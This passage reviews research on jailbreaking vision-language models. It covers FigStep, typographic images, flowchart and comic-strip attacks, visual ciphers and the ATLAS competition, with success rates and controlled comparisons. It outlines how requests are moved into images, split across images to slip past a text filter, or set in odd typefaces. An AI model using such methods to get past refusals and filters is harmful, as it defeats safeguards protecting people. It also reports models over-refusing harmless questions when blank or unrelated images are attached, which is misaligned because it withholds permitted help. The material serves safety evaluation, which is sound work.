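Gong and colleagues also compared FigStep with other attacks on the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4. They used 150 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the model had answered when they were typed plainly. DeepInception, a text-only attack that wraps the request in a story within a story, succeeded on 52% of the illegal-activity questions, 22% of the hate-speech questions and 54% of the malware questions. FigStep did better on every topic, with 82%, 38% and 86%. Still, DeepInception's results show that a change of framing could get past many refusals without an image.

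Another attack moved only the key harmful word or phrase into an image and left the rest of the request typed. If the model's refusals depended mainly on spotting harmful typed words, this attack should have worked nearly as well as FigStep, but it succeeded on only 28%, 18% and 30% of the questions. This comparison is less controlled than the six-version table because the attacks also differed in their wording, but it supports the same conclusion.

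Typed requests in cipher rarely succeeded, with rates of 0%, 4% and 2%, perhaps because a small model that can't decode a cipher can't answer the harmful request.

The exact wording of the typed instruction mattered much less than the kind of task. Gong and colleagues tried three other instructions with the same meaning as the original. Their success rates, as scored by an AI judge, ranged from 56% to 68% across the three models, compared with 64% to 72% for the original. FigStep therefore does not seem to have depended on a particular phrase that a developer could block.

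The quality of the lettering mattered more for some models than for others. With two other styles of image, the AI judge's figure for MiniGPT-4 fell from 72% to 46% and 22%, while LLaVA's fell only from 72% to 68% and 64%. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model recognises images. Improving a model's reading could therefore make the same attack more effective.

### How the attacks fare on newer models

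In 2026, Azulay and colleagues retested FigStep and several other older attacks on six newer models. They took the requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and used a panel of three AI judges. With one try per request, FigStep succeeded 3.0% of the time on GPT-5.2, 33.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% on Qwen3-VL-235B, the larger of the two Qwen models.

Three of the older attacks come from the MM-SafetyBench test set. TYPO shows a harmful phrase as text in an image, SD shows a generated picture of the subject without text, and SD+TYPO combines the two. HADES, a separate attack, also combines text with a harmful picture. Each cell gives the success rate with one try, then with five.

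| Model | FigStep | TYPO | SD+TYPO | SD | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% / 3.8% | 3.8% / 5.7% | 3.4% / 6.1% | 6.3% / 10.8% | 1.0% / 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% / 10.1% | 4.4% / 5.0% | 6.8% / 6.8% | 7.6% / 7.6% | 11.0% / 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1% / 10.1% | 11.9% / 11.9% | 20.3% / 20.3% | 22.2% / 22.2% | 9.0% / 12.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.3% / 11.3% | 32.7% / 37.7% | 45.3% / 60.8% | 41.1% / 56.3% | 25.0% / 32.0% |
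| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% / 45.9% | 5.0% / 5.0% | 11.5% / 11.5% | 6.3% / 6.3% | 6.0% / 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 37.0% / 49.1% | 24.5% / 33.3% | 29.1% / 44.6% | 32.9% / 48.7% | 8.0% / 11.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82.5% from 2023, because that average came from human judges, who were more lenient than the AI judge that Gong and colleagues tried on the same kind of answers. People counted 92%, 90% and 82% of FigStep attacks on the three models as successful, while the AI judge counted 72%, 72% and 64%. The AI judge's figures are a fairer comparison for the five-try results from 2026. Four of the newer models are far below them, at 11.3% or less. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B are also lower, at 45.9% and 49.1%, but part of that difference could come from the new requests and the stricter definition of success.

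The models' weaknesses also depend on the attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to a third of FigStep requests but only 5.0% of TYPO requests. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the opposite pattern, with 11.3% for FigStep and 32.7% for TYPO. Both attacks put harmful words in an image as text, so a refusal check that ignored such text should have missed both. It seems more likely that each model handles some tasks better than others, though the results could also reflect how well it understands each attack.

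With one try, SD images were more effective than lettering (TYPO) on all six models, by 1 to 10 points. Whatever weakens refusal in these tests isn't specific to written text.

Five tries at each FigStep request got Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 45.9% of them. If every request had a 33% chance of being answered on each independent try, the figure would be about 86%, so the model seems to answer some requests readily and refuse others almost every time. Four extra tries did not raise the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3-VL-32B.

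The comparison doesn't include plain typed requests, so it gives limited evidence about the effect of putting a request in an image. Qwen3-VL-235B might have answered some of the 37% even if they had been typed. The low rates for GPT-5.2 are easier to interpret, because a model that answers only 3% of requests in images fails on few of them, whatever the cause.

Developers have had FigStep's code and questions for years, so they may have trained their models against it specifically, though Azulay and colleagues didn't test this. Resistance to the older attacks did not extend to every disguise. Gemini 3 Flash answered 10.1% of FigStep requests on the first try, but 90.6% of requests spelled out in picture symbols.

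### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a document describing the model's safety tests, treated text in images as a risk before FigStep appeared. OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether images gave attackers a new way to attack the model. It also tested screenshots of its text refusal dataset and reported that the system refused 100% of them, meeting its internal target.

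The 100% figure is for the whole product. OpenAI tested the model together with a separate refusal system and also ran images through a tool that extracts text and scores it for harmful content. Such a filter can stop a request that the model would have answered, so the figure doesn't show how well the model's own safety training covers text in images.

According to the GPT-4V system card, OpenAI trained the model to refuse illicit requests that mix text and images by taking typed requests and replacing up to two harmful phrases in each with photographs, such as a picture of a knife for "kill". After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. For text written in images, the specific safeguard the card describes is the text-extraction filter. OpenAI evidently recognised both problems, but the card describes training examples only for the photographs.

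Gong and colleagues got a less reassuring result from the same product a few months later. With GPT-4V, FigStep succeeded on 34% of their 50 questions, compared with 18% for plain typed questions. They gave FigStep ten tries per question, twice as many as in their main experiment. With GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, FigStep succeeded on 48%, compared with 28% for typed questions.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 100%. The typed baselines show that either the two groups disagreed about which answers were harmful, or the products answered some harmful requests whether they were typed or shown in an image. The 50 questions included requests for expert advice, for example. OpenAI's screenshots also came from an ordinary refusal dataset, while FigStep asks the model to finish a text. A model could refuse every blunt request in a screenshot and still answer one that looks like a writing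 exercise.

The filter probably stopped some attacks too. When Gong and colleagues split the harmful phrase across several images, so that no single image contained it, the attack's success rate rose to 70% on GPT-4V and 62% on GPT-4o. They take this as evidence that the split got past the filter and exposed the model's own weakness. But splitting the phrase also requires the model to piece it together, and part of the rise could come from that added task.

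OpenAI's later image tests are broader. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores between 93.5% and 100% for GPT-4o, o3 and two versions of GPT-5 in six categories, including hate, self-harm and attack planning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses image tests that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT Agent, which consist of disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline on hate was not statistically significant.

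Unlike the 2023 screenshot test, these tests score the share of responses that are safe, which can include harmless partial answers and misreadings as well as refusals. OpenAI says it runs its main safety tests without the outer safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. That makes them more useful for judging safety training, but the card's section on vision doesn't separate images of text from other images.

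Anthropic reports that, on its standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. This summary gives no separate result for requests written in images.

OpenAI published a figure for requests written in images in 2023, but there is no clear public equivalent for the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic may well run such a test without publishing the results. A high score on images in general can't replace that test. If written requests made up a tenth of the test images, a model could give harmful answers to half of them and still score 95%.

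## Attack experiments with flowcharts and comic panels

A flowchart of a harmful procedure also presents text in an image, but divides it among boxes joined by arrows. Flowcharts have got past refusals on some models that resist plain lettering. This could be because of the layout, because a flowchart usually contains more text than a bare request, or because the user typically asks the model to explain a process. Most flowchart experiments changed all three at once. A 2026 study of comic strips separated these factors better because the researchers also typed out the stories they had drawn.

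### What FC-Attack found

In *FC-Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model break each harmful request into steps, then drew the steps as a flowchart. They sent the target model the chart with a harmless-sounding typed instruction to add detail to the steps shown. They used 50 harmful requests from a standard collection and drew each chart in three layouts (top to bottom, left to right, and S-shaped). GPT-4o judged the answers of seven models.

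Zhang and colleagues counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the request's three charts got a harmful answer. By that measure, it succeeded on 90% to 94% of requests with four of the models, but on only 30% with GPT-4o, 10% with GPT-4o mini and 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Request, typed | Request and steps, typed | FigStep | One flowchart (average of three layouts) | Any of three flowcharts |
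|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2% | 36% | 30% | 77% | 94% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6% | 16% | 62% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0% | 0% | 36% | 87% | 90% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Letting the attacker try three layouts instead of one doubled the success rate on GPT-4o, from 15% to 30%. It made little difference on Qwen2-VL, which refused or failed on mostly the same few requests in every layout. Across the seven models, a single chart succeeded 47% of the time on average, while at least one of the three succeeded 59% of the time.

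A single chart beat FigStep on every model, though by very different margins. On InternVL-2.5, the chart succeeded 70% of the time and FigStep never did, while on LLaVA-NeXT the chart succeeded 72% of the time and FigStep 62%. These gaps reflect more than the use of boxes and arrows, because an FC-Attack chart already contains some of the steps, whereas FigStep requires the model to write them all. Supplying steps could also inflate the chart's score, since a model that only rewords and expands them still produces harmful text for the judge to read, even though the attacker learns little from it.

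### The same steps, typed

To check whether the content alone was enough, Zhang and colleagues typed the request and the steps without an image. On Gemini 1.5, adding the typed steps raised the success rate from 2% to 36%, nearly half the increase from using a flowchart instead of the plain typed request. LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL-2.5 showed smaller increases, and the other four models stayed at 0%.

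Putting the steps in a chart made a much larger difference on several models. Qwen2-VL went from 0% to 87% and InternVL-2.5 from 6% to 70%. These figures are averages for a single chart, so the extra tries can't explain the increases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' defences are weaker for images than for text.

The gap between the flowchart and typed results may reflect both the switch to images and a difference in instructions. The typed version reportedly contained the harmful request and the steps, while the flowcharts came with an instruction to elaborate. If the typed version lacked that instruction, part of the gap comes from the framing. The missing control is the same text, typed, with the same instruction to elaborate.

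### One step, and a different typeface

Zhang and colleagues also shortened the charts. With one-step charts, the attack still succeeded on 86% of requests with Gemini 1.5, counting a request as a success if any of the three layouts worked. The figures for LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and InternVL-2.5 were 70%, 88% and 82%. A one-step chart has hardly any sequence to follow, so the order of the boxes can't be the main reason these attacks worked. But the researchers still asked the model to elaborate, so the result is stronger evidence against the layout as the cause than against the framing.

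Longer charts made the attack more effective on some models. The full chart raised LLaVA-NeXT's rate from 70% to 92% and GPT-4o's from 14% to 30%. Gemini 1.5 peaked at 98% with three or five steps, then fell to 94% with the full chart, perhaps because the text became too dense for the resolution at which the model processes images. No layout was consistently best. The left-to-right layout was the most effective on GPT-4o and the least effective on InternVL-2.5.

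Changing the typeface led Claude 3.5 to answer more requests. It answered 4% of requests (2) in the original lettering and 28% (14) in a decorative script, again counting a request as answered if any of three layouts worked. The script was one of five hard-to-read typefaces that Zhang and colleagues tried. All five beat the original lettering on Claude, with an average of 18%, and the script had the highest rate. GPT-4o never rose above the 30% it answered in the original lettering.

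A typeface changes neither the meaning of a request nor the task, so the framing account does not explain Claude's result. The token-channel account also fits the result poorly, because if Claude's refusals ignored text in images, ordinary lettering should have worked at least as well as decorative lettering. The result fits the displaced-signal account, on which unusual letters could weaken the refusal signal while remaining legible enough for the model to answer. But Zhang and colleagues did not report having Claude copy out the charts to check that it could read them, and a separate text-reading filter, if the company ran one, could also have missed the odd lettering.

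Other incidental details can have effects of this size. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared two renderings of the same tiled attack image on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small open models. The renderings differed in padding and borders, and their success rates differed by 19 points with one attempt per request.

They also tested whether dividing an image into more regions weakens refusal. Their early tests were flawed because adding regions also changed how visible the harmful text was. When they kept its visibility constant, the number of regions had no detectable effect. They did not test flowcharts, but their result does not support the idea that a busy layout makes a model less likely to detect the harm in a request.

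### Other tests of flowcharts

An earlier study had reported even higher rates on GPT-4o. Zou, Li and Chen (2024), in *Image-to-Text Logic Jailbreak*, drew 70 harmful flowcharts by hand and asked seven models to describe each picture and fill in the details of the process. With one chart per request, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4V, while its success rate on five open models ranged from 17.1% to 84.3%. They also had an image generator draw charts for 520 requests. On the 70 requests in both sets, the success rate on GPT-4o fell to 17.1% with the machine-drawn charts.

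Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to the poor quality of the generated charts, which matched the requests less closely. A chart that the model understands better is therefore more dangerous, the opposite of what we would expect if these attacks worked because the model misread the request. They describe 70 charts as too few for a comprehensive evaluation, and they did not compare the charts with typed requests. Their 92.8% is also far above the 15% for a single FC-Attack chart on GPT-4o, which shows how much the results depend on the charts, the instruction, the model version and the judge.

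Flowchart attacks still worked on much newer models. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,100 ready-made flowchart attacks on each of several models and reported success rates of 37.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61.0% on GPT-5.4, 71.4% on GPT-5.5 and 63.5% to 70.8% on three versions of Claude Opus. By comparison, Azulay and colleagues found that FigStep succeeded only 4.0% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro with one try.

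The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Gallivanone and colleagues used an automatic classifier to judge the attacks, and they note that new models often give long, cautious answers containing some harmful content, which the classifier can count as successful attacks. They recommend using the figures to compare models and attacks, not as absolute rates. As in the tests by Azulay and colleagues, a model's resistance depended on the attack. On Claude Opus 4.7, flowcharts succeeded 63.5% of the time and an attack with disguised lettering only 2.8%. On GPT-5.5, disguised lettering succeeded 84.6% of the time, more often than flowcharts.

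### Competition entries that moved text out of the image

*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the ATLAS Challenge, a 2025 competition in which 86 teams attacked vision-language models. Each request paired one image with one typed prompt, and scores were average attack success rates.

The eventual winners used flowcharts but scored only 66.67 in the first phase, well down the table. They blamed this on putting too many of their persuasive instructions in the image, because the models understood text in images less well than typed text. For the second phase they moved some of these instructions into the typed prompt and scored 93.56. The second phase also had new requests and an additional model, so this was not a controlled test. That phase was harder for most teams, though, and the first-phase leader fell from 96.95 to 66.22.

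The winners kept the harmful request in the image throughout. Their experience suggests that an image works well for the request but poorly for complicated instructions about how to answer it. FigStep also puts the request in the image and the instructions in the text prompt.

They also criticised FC-Attack for putting a lot of harmful content in the chart, which they said mainly exploits a model's ability to read. Their own charts contained the request and some general headings, but no harmful steps. These charts still succeeded on 125 of 150 requests with Qwen2-VL and 126 of 150 with InternVL2, before they added role-play and other typed tricks.

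The layout itself added less. When the winners put everything in a single box, successes fell from 150 to 138 on Qwen2-VL and from 148 to 146 on InternVL2. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, but the runners-up started lower and still gained only about 10 points from adding a flowchart, going from 75.54 to 85.27. The third-placed team used no flowchart in the second phase. Its images showed a single sentence with some words abbreviated, and it scored 89.11, almost the same as the runners-up's 89.33.

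### Comic strips with a typed control

A comic strip also sets text in a visual sequence, but it tells a story instead of listing steps. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) puts a harmful request in the last panel of a three-panel comic and uses a typed prompt to ask the model to play a comic writer and finish the story. The researchers tested 200 harmful requests on 20 models, with up to five comics per request, each calling for a different kind of text, such as an article, a speech or a set of instructions. Three automatic judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was harmful.

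| Model | Request, typed | Request over an unrelated picture (highest of three) | Most effective kind of comic | Any comic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.0% | 10.5% | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.5% | 3.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.0% | 4.5% | 55.5% | 78.0% |

Just writing the request on a picture didn't help the attacker much, and on Gemini 3 Pro it made success far less likely. This agrees with the FigStep experiments, in which plain questions in images rarely worked. A picture with a plain request on it seems to make some models more cautious in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of harmless requests on sensitive topics when they were typed, and 29% to 36% when they appeared over an unrelated picture. It refused at most 8% of them in each of the five kinds of comic. If the displaced-signal account is right, the unrelated picture shifts the refusal signal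 up and the comic shifts it down.

To find out how much of this was due to the drawings, Tan and colleagues gave three open models the same stories as typed text. In the figures below, a request counts as answered if any of its versions worked.

| Model | Request without a story, typed | Story, typed | Story, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0% | 96.0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 39.0% | 65.5% | 86.0% |
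| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% |

The typed story worked better than the comic on Gemma and nearly as well on Qwen. Only Llama was clearly more vulnerable to the drawn version, and even there the typed story produced over half of the rise in harmful answers. Llama's results also depended on the kind of text the story called for. For a social media post, it gave harmful answers to 20.0% of typed versions and 68.0% of drawn ones, but for an article the figures were 46.0% typed and 34.0% drawn. This reversal would not occur if images simply weakened every refusal by the same amount.

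The attack also worked with a shorter story, as removing the first or second panel barely changed the success rates, which stayed between 83.5% and 95.0%. Tan and colleagues infer that the attack succeeds mainly because of the request and the invitation to complete something. They could not separate the effect of that invitation from that of the role-play, because every comic used both. They also ran the typed control only on models of 12 billion parameters or fewer, so its results may not apply to Gemini or GPT-5. The judges also made errors. Compared with human labels on the harmful requests, they missed 18.3% of harmful answers and flagged 10.0% of harmless ones as harmful.

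### Channel, frame or layout

Flowchart attacks probably work partly because the text arrives in an image and partly because of the task that comes with it, and the balance varies by model. The arrangement of boxes seems to matter least, since one-step charts worked nearly as well as full ones on several models and competition entrants gained at most about 10 points from using a chart.

The relative effects of the image channel and the framing are harder to judge, because the two typed controls disagree. Typing the steps of a flowchart left Qwen2-VL at 0%, while typing the story of a comic brought its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, to within 3 points of the drawn version. The two studies used different models and requests, but they also framed the requests differently. The typed stories still gave the model something to complete, which the typed steps may not have done. This makes the comic study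 the better guide to how much framing can achieve without an image, and suggests that the flowchart comparison overstates the effect of the channel. Llama's results show, though, that the channel can still add to the effect when the story is the same.

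## Tests that put the same request in text and in an image

In a matched test, the model gets each request both as typed text and in an image. The instructions, number of tries and judge then affect both versions equally, so any difference in success rate is more likely to come from the channel. Without the typed version, a high success rate for requests in images is weak evidence about the image channel, because the requests may be mild or the model may rarely refuse anything.

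Pairing also makes a small sample more informative, because only the requests on which the model changes its response count as evidence. Suppose a model answers 22 requests in one version but refuses them in the other, and no request switches the opposite way. If the version made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 22 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)²², or about one in two million.

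A matched pair can still differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. Turning a sentence into a picture can make it harder to read, usually gives the backbone more vectors to process, and adds an image to a conversation that had none.

### Ciphers and riddles

Azulay and colleagues tested typed and visual versions of several ways of disguising a harmful request, using the same six models on which they had retested FigStep. In the cipher attack, the request is in code and the model gets a key. The typed code uses nonsense words and the visual code uses symbols, but the instructions are otherwise the same. In the riddle attack, the model has to work out the harmful parts of the request from analogies, which are either described in words or drawn.

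The table gives the share of 159 harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer. The cipher attack had five tries per request. The riddle attack counted as successful if any combination of the riddles for that request worked.

| Model | Cipher, typed | Cipher, visual | Riddles, typed | Riddles, visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
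| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | not reported | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The visual cipher made a large difference only on Claude Haiku 4.5, where it raised the number of successful attacks from 17 to 65. With a single attempt, the success rate rose from 4.4% to 15.1%. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the text and image versions differ by one request. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to images, but the cipher results clearly support this for only one of the six models.

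Over all tries, Claude refused 95.2% of typed ciphers and 45.8% of visual ones. Misunderstandings rose from 0.6% to 37.2%, while fully harmful answers rose from 3.9% to 13.5%. Most of the lost refusals therefore became misunderstandings, which complicates even Claude's result. The extra harmful answers are harder to attribute to misreading, because Claude had to understand those requests to answer them.

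One possible explanation is that Claude has learned to distrust typed codes. Ciphers have been well known as a way to attack models since the Base64 attacks of 2023, so developers have had time to train against them, whereas a code made of symbols is less familiar. That would be mismatched generalisation, but the gap in safety training would have more to do with the type of disguise than with text being in an image. Testing harmless messages in both codes would have helped to check this explanation by showing whether Claude refuses typed codes whatever they contain.

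The effect also varied by topic. For requests about cybercrime, the attack success rate against Claude rose from 6.1% with the typed cipher to 72.7% with the visual one, but for misinformation it was 33.3% with both. The image therefore probably doesn't weaken every refusal by the same amount.

Qwen3-VL-32B gave fully harmful answers to 59.5% of typed ciphers and 61.6% of visual ones. It refused fewer of the visual ciphers (20.3%, compared with 33.0% of the typed ones) but misunderstood more of them (12.8%, compared with 2.0%), and the two differences nearly cancelled out. This pattern fits the shared-meaning account quite well, since a model that can't decode a request can't tell that it should refuse it.

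The cipher results are also a problem for the token-channel account, which predicts that writing a request out will restore refusal. Models had to decode the request before carrying it out, yet many of these attacks succeeded. A defender could reply that the check applies mainly to what the user typed, or that whether the model refuses is determined before it starts writing.

The riddles worked better as text than as images on all five models tested both ways, mostly because the models misunderstood the drawn versions more often. Over all attempts, Claude misunderstood 37.1% of typed riddles and 67.8% of drawn ones. The models don't seem to have been more careful with images, since Claude refused 37.9% of typed riddles and 25.8% of drawn ones, and refusals on Qwen3-VL-235B also fell, from 27.1% to 12.4%. Azulay and colleagues warn that such attacks may become more effective as models get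 better at interpreting pictures.

Two other attacks replace a harmful object or word with a harmless one and leave the model to infer the original from context. The image versions worked better than the typed versions on some models and worse on others. Replacing objects in pictures succeeded on 45.6% of requests with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 19.0% for the typed version, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 it succeeded on 4.1%, compared with 8.1% for the typed version. Replacing words in pictures succeeded more often than the typed version on Qwen3-VL-235B (51.5% against 29.5%) and less often on Gemini 3 Flash (32.8% against 58.8%).

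These pairs are only loosely matched, because a picture and a set of sentences give the model different clues. The two Qwen models also misunderstood 45% to 64% of attempts in every version, typed or visual. The success rate in these tests therefore depends at least as much on whether the model can solve the puzzle as on whether it will comply.

### Harmful words under a neutral query

A test with ordinary lettering avoids most of that difficulty. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on ten open models before disabling neurons inside them. They combined 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the request itself in plain, handwritten or poster lettering.

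Each condition used three kinds of typed query: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral query that contained no harmful text but said the image showed an activity and asked for the steps. Each combination produced one response, and GPT-4o judged whether it was a refusal.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Request in plain lettering, neutral query | Harmful picture, neutral query |
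|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

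The models refused between 61.7% and 100% of requests that appeared only as text in an image. The typed query was always the same harmless sentence, so these refusals should have been rare if the refusal check responded only to typed words. Some refusals could be a reaction to the query itself, and Li and colleagues' tables don't include the query with a blank image, which would have measured this. But GLM-4.1V refused only 10.4% of harmful pictures shown with the same query, so the query alone can't account for most of the 61.7% it refused when the request was written in the image.

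On average, the models refused 92.6% of typed requests and 87.5% of requests written in an image. The two rates were within 5 percentage points on seven models, but the refusal rate for images was 12 to 18 points lower on the other three: GLM-4.1V, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the smallest Qwen3-VL. Some of that difference may come from framing, since listing the steps of an activity is a different task from answering a direct question.

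The way Li and colleagues chose the requests also affects this comparison. They started with 1,873, cut them to 992 for quality, and then kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This made sense for studying what causes refusals, but it guarantees high refusal rates for the typed versions. If a model's decision on a borderline request is partly chance, this selection favors requests that happened to be refused when typed, so refusals will look less common in any other version. Part of the 5-point gap could therefore come from the selection.

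The selection also removed many requests for which the channel might matter most, which the displaced-signal account says are those just above the refusal threshold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to requests that models already refuse reliably. Their results are strong evidence that models can refuse in response to words in an image, but they don't show that models do this as well as they do with text.

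The low refusal rates for harmful pictures are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read from an image, more than on what the image depicts. But a picture may not make the harmful part of a request as clear as a sentence would. The judge could label a response only as refusal or compliance, so a response that described harmless steps for an ambiguous picture would count as compliance.

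The unrelated harmless questions provide more evidence that models react to harmful lettering. The models refused 0.9% to 6.1% of these questions without an image, and 10.6% to 59.9% when the image contained a harmful request in plain lettering. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1% without an image, 0.9% with a blank image, 8.8% with a harmless photograph, and 54.5% with the harmful lettering.

Some of these refusals have little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.4% of harmless questions that came with a harmless photograph and 18.6% of those that came with a harmful picture. An unrelated image may confuse the model or make it more cautious in general. Images of harmless text would therefore have been a useful control.

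Qwen3.5-9B came closest to the behaviour a developer would want. It refused every request in plain lettering when the query asked for the steps. When the same lettering accompanied an unrelated question, it refused only 10.6% of the time, about the same as for random noise (10.4%). Its refusals seem to depend on whether the user wants help with the harmful text, a distinction that a filter scanning images for dangerous words would not make.

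Adding an image to a typed harmful request usually had little effect on how often models refused. Five models refused more than 90% of such requests in all eight conditions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, however, fell from 90.7% with no image to 76.9% with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image before answering. The smallest Qwen3-VL model refused more often with an image, even a blank one. Its refusal rate was 85.6% without an image and 88% to 99% with one.

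### What a blank image does

A blank image contains nothing to read, so it can show whether an image's presence alone matters. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026; not the FC-Attack group) kept every request as typed text and compared responses with and without a blank white image. Each comparison used the same image file for every request, so the image couldn't carry information about any particular one.

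The test used 100 neutral instructions, 100 harmless questions that sound harmful, and 100 harmful requests, with one try each. The last two sets came from the same test collection. The table shows how often models refused the two harmless sets and how often they gave harmful answers to the harmful requests, first without the image and then with it.

| Model | Refused, neutral | Refused, sensitive-sounding | Harmful answers |
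|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% → 2% | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% → 3% | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five times as many sensitive-sounding questions when they came with a blank image, but no more of the neutral ones. With the image, it also gave no harmful answers to the 18 harmful requests it had answered without it. The image seems to have made Claude more likely to refuse requests it was already close to refusing.

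The displaced-signal account can reproduce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses anything that scores above 0.6. A neutral question scores 0.1, a sensitive-sounding one 0.5 and a mildly harmful request 0.55. If the blank image adds 0.2 to each, the neutral question scores 0.3 and still gets an answer, while the other two score 0.7 and 0.75 and are refused. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would produce the same refusals, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the image strengthens the signal or lowers the threshold. Either way, the image changes how the model treats typed text, which can't be explained just by text losing some of its signal when it arrives in an image.

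Zhang and colleagues report that their first set of sensitive-sounding questions covered only deception and harassment, because they had taken the first 100 questions from a file sorted by topic. They repeated the test on three of the hosted models with 300 questions on ten topics. Refusals rose for every topic on all three models, and the overall effect was larger than before.

### Length, and other controls

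An image takes up many positions in the backbone's input, so a model might refuse more often because the input is longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which they could run themselves. The model refused 54% of the sensitive-sounding questions when they came alone. Adding 2,310 tokens of irrelevant typed filler left the rate at 54%, while adding a large blank image that took up 2,306 positions raised it to 86%. Smaller images raised it to 73% and 76%, but similar amounts of filler did not raise it. Length therefore doesn't explain the effect on this model, though the result may not carry over to Claude.

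Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B because it showed a large effect in a scan of five open models, and selecting it this way could exaggerate the effect's size. However, the rise was 32, 28 and 29 points in three rounds of testing. They ran the model without an outside moderation system, so the effect can come from a model's own weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the immediate predecessor of Qwen3-VL-8B, showed almost no effect.

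The two groups found similar results for Qwen3-VL-8B on neutral questions. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image raised refusals by 3 percentage points, and Li and colleagues, using different questions, found a rise from 2.0% to 5.3%. A test made up only of neutral questions would miss most of the change.

Irrelevant features of the image also affected refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, changing the blank from white to black led the model to refuse 22 more questions, and it didn't answer any that it had previously refused. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a caption about a mountain landscape raised refusals of sensitive-sounding questions from 11% to 71%, compared with 43% for a blank of the same size. If people attach images more often to risky requests, that might justify more caution with images in general, but not more caution with a black rectangle than with a white one.

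If a harmless caption can make Claude refuse more, some of the refusals of unrelated questions that Li and colleagues found in their tests with harmful lettering may be a reaction to lettering of any kind. The two groups tested different models, so this is only a possibility.

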